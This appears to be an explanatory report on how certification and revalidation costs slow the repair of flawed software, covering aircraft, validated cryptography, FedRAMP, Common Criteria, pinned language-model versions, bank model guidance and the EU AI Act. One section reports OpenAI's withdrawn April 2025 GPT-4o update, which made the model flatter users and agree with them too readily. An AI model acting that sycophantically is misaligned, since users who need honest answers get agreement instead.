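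Boeing could not fix the 737 MAX alert by returning to an earlier version of the software. The mistake dated from 2015, two years before the FAA certified the aircraft, so no earlier certified version of the MAX software had a working alert. Keeping an old version approved and available can therefore be a safety measure, but only if a later update introduced the flaw.

#### The cost of going back

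The FAA estimated that changing the software or the computer would take three hours of work and cost $255 in labour per aircraft, or $140,250 for all the affected American aircraft. It had no figures for parts. The estimate also leaves out the cost of cancelled flights, which was probably much larger.

The recall badly disrupted the Colombian airline Avianca because it had kept its software up to date. Adrian Neuhauser, chief executive of its parent company, told investors that Avianca had installed the latest version on almost 92% of its fleet of about 100 A320-family jets. It then had to reverse nearly all of that work, while airlines that had been slower to update had fewer aircraft to change. By 2 December, FlightGlobal reported, Avianca had cancelled about 275 flights, and it had stopped selling tickets for travel until 8 December.

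An airline that remembers this may wait longer before it installs the next update, whatever the update costs to approve or install. Waiting lets other airlines find the faults first, but if every airline waited, nobody would find them. Waiting also leaves old flaws in place. Airlines that went back to the earlier version presumably lost the protection that L104 had added, and regulators evidently thought losing it was the smaller risk.

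The emergency order also accepted only the older software, L103+, so a repaired successor to L104 would have needed further approval to comply. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the order in July, after a consultation opened in April. It still bans L104, but airlines may now install any later version that Airbus has approved for the aircraft. It is unclear whether the narrower wording held back a better version in the meantime, but a directive written in a hurry to remove one flawed version could delay the repaired one.

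## Validated cryptography: when a security patch voids the certificate

The emergency order on the A320 tied airlines to one approved version of the aircraft's software for several months. US federal agencies face a similar but permanent restriction on cryptography, because they are supposed to use only versions that the government has validated. When someone fixes a flaw in one of those versions, the repaired version starts out with no certificate.

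A cryptographic module is the hardware or software, within a defined boundary, that does cryptographic work such as encrypting data or generating keys. It can be a software library, a chip or a security key that plugs into a laptop. Buyers can't easily check this work, since badly encrypted data can look like well-encrypted data. Accredited laboratories therefore test modules against a federal standard called FIPS 140. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a Canadian partner agency then review the laboratory's report and issue a certificate.

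More than 1,000 cryptographic modules have active certificates, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*. Federal agencies that need cryptography to protect information must use a validated module. NIST treats data secured with unvalidated cryptography as unprotected plain text.

### Two duties that conflict

A FIPS 140 certificate lists the version of the module and the environment in which the laboratory tested it. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016) explains that if the vendor patches the module, the certificate stays valid for the original, flawed version but does not cover the patched one.

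Agencies also have a duty to patch their software, partly under directives from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Until NIST validates the patched version, an agency may be unable to meet both this duty and the requirement to use validated cryptography. The conflict is particularly awkward for FedRAMP, which reviews the security of commercial cloud services for federal agencies, because many cloud companies update their software constantly. FedRAMP's *Strengthening the Use of Cryptography to Secure Federal Cloud Systems* (2024) cites CISA figures showing that, of the vulnerabilities attackers are known to exploit, they were using 42% on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days.

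NIST strongly recommends patching first and then having the new version validated through an expedited process. But it leaves the decision to each organisation, and its general rule on unvalidated cryptography makes no exception for patched modules.

### The cost of a new certificate

The expedited process is for changes that correct a published vulnerability. Under NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025), a laboratory must confirm that every security-relevant change in the new version was made to correct the vulnerability. The vendor can make other changes, such as a new version number, only if the repair requires them. NIST charged $2,500 for this process in 2026 (NIST, 2026).

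A vendor can use the fast route for an urgent repair only if it leaves out other security changes. If it has saved up changes so that they share one round of testing, it must use the ordinary update route, for which NIST charges $5,500. That route is open only if the vendor changes less than 30% of the module in each of several categories, such as security services or self-tests. Changing two services out of ten counts as 20%. Larger changes need a full submission, at $16,000 to $19,000.

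Laboratories and consultants cost much more than NIST's fees. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that a full validation takes 18 to 30 months and can easily cost more than $200,000. Revalidating a single repair should cost far less.

### The queue

In a September 2025 talk for the testing company Lightship Security, Lawlor (2025) put the number of modules in active review at 236, with another 243 in laboratory testing and perhaps 15 people working on the whole programme. In July 2026, FedRAMP (2026) counted 285 modules in review and 234 in testing. By late November, NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) had 181 modules in review, and its *IUT List* (2026) had 226 in testing. The July peak in reviews may reflect NIST's deadline of 21 September 2026 for retiring certificates under the older standard, FIPS 140-2. After that date, agencies can use those modules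 only in existing systems.

Some modules in the queue are waiting for a laboratory rather than for NIST. Of the 173 that NIST listed individually in November, 51 were waiting for a laboratory to answer the reviewers' comments. Another 69 were under review, and only 13 were waiting for a review to begin.

The time a module takes varies widely. A security engine from Amazon Web Services had been on NIST's list for 377 days by June 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. It spent 329 of those days waiting for a review to begin and the other 48 in review and comments. *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026) reported that SafeLogic had submitted a module on 19 May 2026. The module was still on the list six months later. Sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for a Linux module records at least 1,366 days. These cases do not show how long the expedited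 route takes for a small repair.

NIST acknowledges that it has struggled to keep up with faster software releases, and it is working on automating its reviews. In February 2024, when only 19 modules had passed under the newer standard, FIPS 140-3, NIST decided to offer interim certificates to modules already in the queue, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*. Interim certificates are valid for two years instead of five, and NIST relies more on the laboratory's work when issuing them. NIST credits them with helping it process submissions much faster, while Lawlor thought they had made little difference to waiting times.

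### A flaw in a validated security key

The YubiKey is a small device for logging in to accounts. Its maker, Yubico, sells ordinary versions and a FIPS Series for customers who need validated cryptography. Both used a cryptographic library from the chip maker Infineon. Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab found a flaw in that library, called EUCLEAK. The duration of one step in a calculation depended on secret numbers, so an attacker who took measurements while the device was running could recover its private key and clone it. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, according to IT Brew's *YubiKey vulnerability allows attackers to clone device* (2024).

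The flaw became public on 3 September 2024. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) rated it moderate because an attacker would need physical possession of the device and specialised equipment. Yubico was already selling ordinary keys with firmware that fixed the flaw. That firmware, version 5.7, was released in early 2024 and replaced Infineon's library with Yubico's own.

Customers who needed the FIPS Series waited much longer for the repair. A laboratory tested firmware 5.7.4 for the series, and Yubico then submitted it to NIST's programme. The company said the new keys would be available "once certified". Yubico announced the certificate on 26 May 2026, almost 21 months after the flaw became public and about two years after the repair reached ordinary customers. Until then, an agency that wanted a repaired YubiKey would have had to buy an ordinary, uncertified one.

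This is good evidence that certification delayed a repair. Yubico sold the repair much sooner where it needed no certificate, and said at the time that it could sell the new FIPS keys only once they were certified. But the need for approval may not explain the whole two years. Yubico was also moving the series from FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3 and adding features, so it probably needed a larger validation than for the repair alone. Some of the time also went on preparation and laboratory testing before NIST received anything.

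Yubico deferred a smaller fix for its FIPS keys to the same release. In May 2024 it fixed a low-severity privacy flaw in its ordinary keys and told FIPS customers in *Security Advisory YSA-2024-02* (2024) that they would get the fix in the next release of their series.

Even instant certification would not have fixed the YubiKeys people already owned, because a YubiKey's firmware cannot be updated after it leaves the factory. Biometric Update's *Side channel vulnerability found in legacy YubiKey firmware* describes the older devices as permanently vulnerable. Their owners could buy new YubiKeys or use a workaround, such as switching to RSA keys, which this flaw does not affect.

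### FedRAMP's preference for patched software

FedRAMP (2025) addressed the conflict between patching and validation for cloud services in a policy that took effect that January. Providers can use an update stream, which supplies the latest patches whether or not NIST has validated them, or a validated module stream, which supplies only the latest validated version even if a newer one exists. Each provider must assess the risks, choose one stream as its default, and record the choice in its security plan. FedRAMP expects providers to stay with one approach because switching is difficult and costly.

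FedRAMP generally prefers patched software without a certificate to validated software with a known flaw. When somebody finds a flaw in software that contains a cryptographic module, the provider must check whether a newer version fixes it. If one does, the provider must install it promptly where possible, even if it is unvalidated. A provider that can't update yet must record a plan to repair the flaw or limit its harm.

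There is an exception if the validated version poses less risk, for example because other measures already stop attackers from exploiting the flaw. The provider should also consider how mature the new software is, how closely it follows the validated code, and whether the vendor has a good record of getting modules validated.

Providers on an update stream must keep evidence that updated major versions are submitted to NIST's validation programme within six months of release. FedRAMP still expects modules to be validated eventually, but it no longer requires providers to wait for the certificate before applying a patch.

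FedRAMP gives two main reasons for this order. Many updates leave the tested cryptographic functions unchanged, so the old tests remain informative. Staying on a validated version can also force a provider to keep outdated versions of other operating system software, which may have severe flaws.

#### Objections and evidence

An update can also damage the cryptography, as when a new compiler removes protective steps from the code. Agencies would then rely on a version that no laboratory had tested. FedRAMP accepts that validation can reveal weaknesses and encourages vendors to run NIST's automated algorithm tests on new releases. But validation also misses some serious weaknesses, including the YubiKey flaw, which was present in both the validated keys and the ordinary ones.

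The six-month rule sets a deadline for submitting a module but none for getting it validated, and it applies only to major versions. A provider that updates often could therefore run unvalidated modules almost all the time.

There seem to be no public data on how many providers chose each stream, or whether they now patch faster. Using an unvalidated module can still count against a provider. In July 2026 FedRAMP advised providers whose FIPS 140-2 modules were about to be retired while the replacements were still in the validation queue. They could keep the old module or move early to the new one, a decision FedRAMP said it "cannot and will not help" them make. Either way, they should record an open vulnerability.

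The newer rules in FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) still accept an update stream of a validated module wherever they accept the module itself, and they require one or the other only for Class D services. They set no six-month deadline of their own. In October 2026 FedRAMP added a note that an update stream does not cover algorithms that NIST has never validated in that module, so a vendor can repair old cryptography under an existing certificate but can't add new algorithms.

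### From asking permission to giving notice

FedRAMP has also relaxed its rules for changes to the rest of a cloud service. Even under the older process in FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, routine patches needed no agency approval, much as most hospital patches need no FDA review. Larger changes needed approval, which the compliance company Ignyte estimates could take three to four months.

FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (February 2026) announced that providers could notify agencies of these changes instead of asking permission. FedRAMP called the old requirement one of the largest incentives for companies to build separate government versions of their services. A separate version can fall behind the commercial one and keep flaws that the company has already fixed for other customers.

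The current rules, in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), sort changes into four classes:

| Class | Examples | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches and bug fixes | No notice needed |
| Adaptive | Replacing a cryptographic module with one that meets the same standards; adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |
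| Transformative | Replacing the company that hosts the service; adding an AI feature that trains on federal customers' data | Give notice 30 and 10 business days before starting, then within 5 business days after finishing and again after verification |
| Certification class change | Moving the whole service to another certification class | Get a new assessment |

Providers classify their own changes and keep records that FedRAMP can inspect. They have some reason to call a transformative change adaptive, because they can then start at once instead of waiting six weeks. But they have much less incentive to delay a repair than they would under a rule that requires approval. In an emergency, they can make even a transformative change first and send the notices afterwards. FedRAMP can still demand advance approval from a provider under a formal plan to correct past problems.

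The new process is still optional for most existing providers. FedRAMP hoped that most providers on Rev5, its older certification track, would adopt it by the end of 2026. It becomes mandatory for existing certifications on 1 January 2027, though Rev5 providers have a grace period until 1 June. It is therefore too early to tell whether agencies get repairs sooner.

### Known flaws in Common Criteria products

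Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying security products. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) used software to match its certificates with the US government's public database of vulnerabilities. They linked at least one vulnerability to 88 of 1,631 active certificates (about 5%) and 274 of 3,725 archived ones (about 7%).

The true shares are probably higher, because many flaws never enter the database, especially those in smart cards. But only 89% of the product matches were correct in a sample the researchers checked by hand, and the method also counts flaws in parts of a product that the laboratory never evaluated.

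About 41% of the vulnerabilities were public before the product received its certificate. Vendors may have patched these products before certification, and the public documents often don't show whether they did, so the figure does not prove that laboratories approved products with unrepaired flaws. The other 59% became public after certification, when a repair would mean changing a certified product.

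Common Criteria lets vendors make minor changes through a maintenance update, without repeating the whole evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 of these updates for products with vulnerabilities disclosed after certification. One fixed three vulnerabilities three years after the product was certified, although all three had been public even before that. Another changed the instructions to keep a vulnerable feature switched off, which suggests that the vendor had left the flaw in place. In several, vendors argued that a flaw lay outside the evaluated part of the product, but gave their reasons only in a confidential report. The updates do not show whether recertification costs caused any of the delays.

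Known flaws also rarely seem to end a certificate early. The researchers found 43 certificates that lasted less than a year, and only two of them had a known vulnerability.

One flaw can affect many certificates, because certified products often contain other certified products. In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in an Infineon library that generates RSA keys. Janovsky and colleagues linked it directly to 16 certificates and found 119 more that referred to those, though some of these products may not have used the flawed part. Estonia's national identity cards did use the library. An Austrian company's report on the flaw had gone to every EU member state that June, but it named other products. The Estonian government did not learn that its cards were affected until September, shortly before an election in which people could use them to vote online.

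## Companies that pin language models to a fixed version

A company that builds a language model into its product usually has no government certificate to lose when the model changes. But its own test results cover one version of the model, much as a laboratory's report covers one version of a cryptographic module. If the company pins that version, it can put off retesting until it switches to another. It usually has to switch eventually, because the model runs on the provider's computers and the provider shuts old versions down.

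### Snapshots and aliases

A customer's software sends requests to the provider through an API, and each request includes a model's name. Some names refer to a snapshot, one fixed version of a model. Others are aliases, which the provider can redirect to a newer snapshot. For example, "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929" was a snapshot from the AI company Anthropic, and "claude-sonnet-4-5" was an alias for the latest snapshot of the same model. In 2025, according to Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, the company typically switched aliases to a new snapshot within a week of its release and recommended specific snapshots for products in use.

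Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that, starting with the Claude 4.6 models, even a model name without a date refers to a fixed snapshot, and any updated version gets a new name.

A snapshot fixes the model's parameters and configuration. Anthropic can still change the software around them, including the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers that filter harmful content, and the sampling logic that turns the model's probabilities into words. These changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. The settings customers can send with a request may also change. Anthropic's API version of 21 October 2026 rejects the "temperature" setting, which controls how random the answers are, for every model. Earlier versions still accept it for older models.

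*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a possible case of such a change. A database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that the provider had silently changed its infrastructure. But a language model can give different answers to the same request even when nothing has changed, so one failure is weak evidence.

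Anthropic does not change the parameters of an existing snapshot, so it can't fix a flaw by retraining without releasing a new version. Customers who stay on the old version keep the flaw. Anthropic can still add a filter around the old version, which reaches pinned customers immediately and requires no work from them. A filter might catch instructions for making a weapon, but it would probably do little about a model that misreads dates in invoices.

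### How a company changes models

GitLab, which sells a platform for software developers, uses models from several providers in its AI features. GitLab's *Model Migration Process* sets out how its engineers replace one:

1. They look up which features use the old model and list the ones affected.
2. They run tests on possible replacements, feature by feature.
3. They adjust the prompts, the written instructions that go to the model with each request, and give each new prompt its own version number.
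4. They turn on the new model for a small percentage of users and gradually increase the share.
5. If something goes wrong, they switch those users back to the old model.

GitLab allows one to two weeks for a simple update from the same provider, such as from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 3.7. It allows one to two months for a new provider or an update that breaks existing features. These are planning estimates rather than measurements. When a provider announces that it will shut down a model, GitLab aims to finish switching two to four weeks before the shutdown, which leaves some time to switch back.

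The customer service software company Verint ran a more elaborate search for a replacement when Claude 3 Haiku neared retirement. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a Verint system that handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions. Eleven models passed the company's checks on matters like bias, privacy, licensing and cost. The team dropped two that could not reliably produce the required output format, then compared the rest with the old model on public questions and some of the company's own.

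Verint has more than a dozen products that use language models, and migrations from one model to another come up roughly every 12 months. In one migration, the team chose Qwen3-32B for most uses. It was cheaper and faster than Claude 3 Haiku, and its rate of correct answers on Verint's own questions was an estimated 9.8 percentage points higher (90% interval 4.2 to 16.2). The comparison had to allow for mistakes by the automatic graders, because even the best one passed an estimated 38% of the wrong answers in Verint's test set. The team estimated how often the graders were wrong using 146 answers that people had graded by hand.

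Sometimes a new model is more capable, but the old prompts work less well on it. Tursio sells software that lets people search business databases in ordinary language. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tursio's prompts passed 100% of the company's tests on GPT-4-32k, but only 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. For example, GPT-4.1 left out the sorting step when a user asked how something had changed over time. After the company rewrote its prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

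The old tests covered only what the software already did, so Tursio also wrote 110 questions based on customers' queries to prepare for later migrations. Tursio had already needed to move twice, first from GPT-4-32k to GPT-4.5-preview, and then again when OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4.5-preview.

#### Effort measured in code

In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) matched 5,139 model migrations in the code of open-source GitHub projects to official retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of these, 3,933 involved models that had already been shut down. Most of the migrations were small. A typical application that only sent prompts to a model needed six added lines in two files. Applications with a fine-tuned model, which the customer had trained further on its own data, needed a median of 693 added lines, because the tuning did not carry over to the replacement.

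Lines of code don't measure the hours spent on testing, and many of these projects may have done little testing. Only 4.5% of developers' descriptions of their changes mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, and 11% of the changes added evaluation code. Some developers may have tested the new model without recording it. Still, a company with no outside certifier largely decides for itself how much revalidation to do, and so how much an update costs.

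### Regressions after an update

Suppose a company tests a support assistant on 1,000 questions, and the old model gets 800 right while the new one gets 820. The new model may have corrected 80 of the old errors and introduced 60 negative flips, which are questions the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

They make up 6% of all the questions, or 7.5% of those the old model got right. Researchers use both kinds of percentage, which are not directly comparable because the second is always at least as large. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* uses the second.

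Random variation can also look like a regression. If both versions answer a question correctly 70% of the time, and a tester asks each once, there is a 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% chance that the old version is right and the new one is wrong. Testers have to ask each version the same question many times to tell whether the new one is really worse at it.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, did this for three OpenAI models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They put 900 public test questions to each model 50 times, changing nothing in the request except the model's name. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if the change was statistically significant and the success rate had moved by at least 20 percentage points. These were the results for the two consecutive updates:

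| Update | Type of question | Change in accuracy (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
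| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every update reliably improved answers to some questions and worsened answers to others, even where the overall score rose. When Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels at random, their method almost never found a reliable change, so chance explains very few of these differences.

They also simulated a tester who asks each question only once. Across all their comparisons, including a direct move from GPT-5.4 to Sol, this tester would have seen an answer go from right to wrong in only 87 of the 202 cases that had reliably got worse. The tester would also have seen 88 other answers go from right to wrong, including eight on questions where the new model had reliably improved.

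How much an update breaks can depend on how the customer uses the answers. On the instruction-following test, Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking but only 0.04 points below under marking that forgave small differences in format. A program that expects an exact format could stop working after a change that a person reading the answers might barely notice. *Test Before You Deploy* reports similar problems in a small manual test of Claude models. For instance, Sonnet 4 wrote a function in JavaScript when the task called for Python.

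#### Other models and limits of the evidence

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) found the same pattern in smaller models. The study put 2,000 questions to two versions each of Llama and Qwen, ten times per version. Overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen. Most questions showed no reliable change, and over half were so easy or so hard that scores had little room to change. Among the questions with more room to change, Llama improved on 34% and got worse on 28%, and Qwen improved on 47% and got worse on 39%.

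These rates are probably higher than most customers would see. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models scored neither very high nor very low, and a routine business task may leave less room for change. Unlike Tursio, neither study adapted its prompts to the new model. Some of the regressions might therefore disappear after a few days' work on the prompts, but the customer has to find them first.

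Another option is to keep both versions and send risky requests to the old one. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* tested this on models with public weights and called it a proof of concept. The warning signs it used include internal data that providers don't expose through an API. The method also stops working once the old version is no longer available.

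### Whether customers keep versions with known flaws

Customers have good reason to test a new model version before switching to it, because it may do worse than the old one on some tasks. That testing also gives them a reason to switch less often. But there is little evidence that companies knowingly keep flawed models to avoid retesting.

Verint is perhaps the closest case, though the published account does not show that it knew of a particular flaw and decided to leave it. The company kept Claude 3 Haiku in service until the model's retirement approached, even though it answered fewer questions correctly than most of the possible replacements. Verint considered the model's quality good enough, and the account suggests that it learned how much better the alternatives were only when the retirement forced it to test them. A company that rarely tests new models may not find out that better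 ones are available.

Kim estimated that 82% of migrations away from retired models came after the shutdown date (95% interval 79% to 84%). The share of all users who wait that long must be lower, because the study left out changes made more than 30 days before the provider announced the retirement. It also covered open-source projects, some of which nobody may have been using when the model shut down. In 45% of the genuine post-shutdown migrations that two coders checked, the developer described a planned change and mentioned no breakage.

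The cost of retesting probably doesn't explain most of these delays, since few of the projects recorded any tests. Some developers didn't know about the retirement until their software returned an error. Others had software that hid the error, such as an application for identifying dog breeds that answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

#### Users who wanted to keep GPT-4o

The clearest case of people keeping a version with a known problem involves individual ChatGPT users. Fortune (2026) reported that critics had called a version of GPT-4o almost sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then restored it after some paying users said they needed more time to move important uses, such as creative work, according to OpenAI (2026).

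OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though business customers could use it in their own custom assistants until 3 April. Just before then, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, which Fortune estimated at about 100,000 people. They disliked the newer model partly because OpenAI had added guardrails to detect possible health concerns and discourage the kind of relationship some users had formed with GPT-4o. VentureBeat reported one critic's view that people campaigned to save GPT-4o because it had become so good at pleasing them, and that this was the problem.

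This shows that users can resist a repair, but they did so mainly because they liked the old behaviour. OpenAI accepted users' need for time to move existing work as a reason to restore the model, and that need is closer to a revalidation cost. Neither reason shows what companies using the API would do.

Providers probably have better evidence. Anthropic lets each customer export its own usage by model, so Anthropic could presumably work out how many customers stay on old versions and for how long. It would still have to ask those customers whether retesting stopped them from switching.

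### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Sometimes a new version introduces a flaw. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users and agree with them far too readily. Users soon complained, and within days OpenAI began restoring the earlier version. OpenAI later said the update had done well in its usual evaluations and in trials with a small group of users, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy.

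A company calling a dated GPT-4o snapshot through the API would have avoided the bad update, since a snapshot's parameters do not change. ChatGPT users could not pin a version. As in the A320 recall, the repair was quick because an older version was ready to use, and OpenAI could install it for everyone at once. If the flaw had been in a pinned snapshot, each customer would have had to change its own software.

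The episode is therefore a reason to wait a little before adopting a new version, but a much weaker reason to stay on an old one for a year. Serious problems that users notice at once tend to appear in the first days or weeks, so a pinned customer can wait for others to find them, then run its own tests and switch.

### Retirement as a forced update

Customers can stay on a pinned model only until the provider retires it. After that, requests to it fail, so customers must move to another model or lose the feature that depends on it. This puts much more pressure on them to update than any regulator put on Georgia to update its voting machines.

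OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, three months for specialised variants and image generators, and perhaps only two weeks for previews. It can shorten these periods for safety or compliance reasons. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. It gave 61 days' notice before shutting down Claude Sonnet 4.5, a September 2025 snapshot, on 30 November 2026.

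OpenAI has not always given its minimum of six months' notice. On 14 October 2026 it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions in the API on 14 January 2027, three months later. It gave no reason on its deprecations page.

Notice periods matter because testing takes time. If GitLab had 60 days' notice and wanted to finish two to four weeks early, it would have 32 to 46 days for the work. That would be enough for a simple update but not for a migration that needed two months.

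Customers of software companies may have even less time. Workato, which sells a platform on which businesses build AI agents, gives its customers 30 days to test a replacement model themselves, according to its *AI model versions*. It then switches them automatically, 14 days before the old model's deprecation date. This prevents an outage, but customers that have not finished testing get the new model anyway.

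#### Evidence on notice periods

Kim found that migrations came earlier when companies gave longer notice. When Anthropic gave 60 to 76 days' notice for three older models, between 86% and 98% of migrations came after the shutdown. For OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice, about 13% came after the shutdown. Across both companies' retirements, doubling the notice period was associated with roughly 60% to 65% lower odds of a late migration.

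The comparison doesn't prove that longer notice causes people to move earlier. It covered only 13 retirements. The Assistants API was an interface rather than a single model, and leaving it meant rewriting code, which may have encouraged planning. One OpenAI model had six months' notice, and 97% of its migrations were still late.

Longer notice also keeps a flawed version in service for longer. OpenAI's exception for safety helps with this in serious cases. Anthropic says it retires models to free up capacity for new ones, so fixing flaws may not be the main motive for ordinary retirements. It acknowledges that users lose models they value and that researchers can no longer study them. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again at some point.

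#### Skipping versions

If a model has a fixed retirement date, the customer will have to pay to test a newer version eventually, so moving early mainly brings that cost forward. But a customer that moves every time a better version appears will pay for testing much more often.

Anthropic released four other Opus models between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5, the replacement it now recommends. A customer that tested and adopted every new model through Opus 5.5 would migrate five times. A customer that waited for the retirement notice in November 2026 could migrate once, straight to Opus 5.5, but would have gone about a year without any repairs in the versions it skipped. This is the same choice as saving up repairs for one release, except that the provider sets the deadline.

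A retired version is sometimes still available. Amazon and Google set their own retirement schedules for some of the Claude models they host, so a model may be available there after Anthropic has shut it down elsewhere. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep a retired model running. Customers with the strongest reasons to avoid retesting might therefore be able to keep an old version.

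#### Customers' objections

Developers on OpenAI's forum have asked the company to keep old models until an equivalent replacement exists. In *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17, 2026 API Endpoint*, one wrote that the proposed replacements refused more requests and structured their answers less predictably. Another participant disputed the post's accuracy. In *Is GPT 4.1 Mini API getting retired?*, a developer wanted a fast, literal and predictable model, and argued that models that reason before answering were not a direct substitute. In *Deprecation of chat-gpt-4o-latest*, another developer offered to pay more to keep the old model.

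These are individual complaints, and the developers had no obvious way to show that their tests were representative. Some of the extra refusals may have been fixes, if the old model had answered requests it should have declined. But the objections about speed and format are consistent with the regressions researchers have measured. They also go beyond the cost of testing, because a customer can test thoroughly and still find no replacement that does the same job.

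OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models together with the models they came from, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers can't start new training on its self-service platform. A customer that depends on a fine-tuned model may then have to rebuild its product with prompts alone or train a model elsewhere.

### Banks and model validation

Validation may now give American banks less reason to put off model updates than it once did. Banks have tested and documented their statistical models under supervisors' guidance for years, and American guidance from 2011 said that they should validate material changes. The agencies replaced that guidance with a much less strict version on 17 April 2026.

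The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* says that the timing and extent of validation vary with several factors, including how often and how much the model changes. It does not explicitly require a bank to revalidate a model after a material change. A small adjustment to a minor model may therefore need little work, while a new version of a model behind major lending decisions would presumably need a good deal. The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

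It also covers models a bank buys from vendors. The bank should understand how the model works, validate it and keep monitoring its results, even if the vendor won't reveal the code or data. This is harder than validating the bank's own model, which may make a bank reluctant to accept a vendor's update.

The guidance gives banks a way to install an urgent repair before validation is complete. Validation generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent business need can start using a model earlier if it tells the people affected about the model's limitations and applies suitable controls, such as restricting what the model does or watching its results more closely. FedRAMP prefers patched but unvalidated cryptography for similar reasons.

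The guidance is not binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor management of the bank's models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The guidance also excludes generative AI, so it does not apply to a bank's chatbot built on Claude or GPT. The agencies said such models were too new and changing too quickly, and left each bank to decide on controls through its own risk management. The agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative AI, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks.

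A bank may still choose to validate every new version of a language model as thoroughly as it once validated changes to its credit models. Any resulting delay comes from the bank's own policy, so looser federal guidance would not necessarily shorten it. The bank also has to finish validating the new version within the provider's notice period, which can be as short as 60 days for a Claude model.

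## AI law that exempts old systems until they are changed

The European Union's AI Act may soon give companies a legal reason to keep an old version of an AI system. The Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, but exempts those already on the market until somebody significantly changes their design. The requirements start to apply in December 2027, so there are no cases yet of companies holding back repairs to keep the exemption, and its effects can only be predicted from the text.

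A system can be high-risk because its maker intends it for a sensitive use listed in the Act, such as hiring, education or law enforcement. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs outside assessment under other EU safety law, as many medical devices do.

### What counts as a substantial modification

Before selling a high-risk system, its maker must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on training data, human oversight and accuracy. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, makers of hiring tools assess their own systems, while makers of biometric systems sometimes need an outside body. A self-assessment involves no queue or outside reviewer, but it still takes work. The maker must fully document the procedure and have the records ready for the authorities, according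 to the *Conformity assessment guideline* from the Spanish AI agency AESIA.

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change, made after the system goes on sale, that the maker did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. A recital reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example.

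A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if only the system's current customer will use the new version. However, according to Schnurr's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the EU's general guide to product rules lets makers skip tests on anything the modification does not affect.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after it goes on sale are not substantial modifications if the maker specified them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This exception does not cover locked models, which do not continue to learn. But the definition of a substantial modification excludes any change that the maker planned in the initial assessment, so the maker of a locked model could probably plan for retraining too, much as American device makers do with the FDA's predetermined change control plans.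 Makers therefore have a reason to describe many possible changes in their initial assessment.

A planned change to one AI system can still make another worse. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that score to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The first system's maker retrains it under a plan agreed in advance, and its scores for elderly patients become more accurate. The alarm system now receives scores unlike those it was tested on and may get worse, although nobody has changed it.

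### Which systems are exempt, and until when

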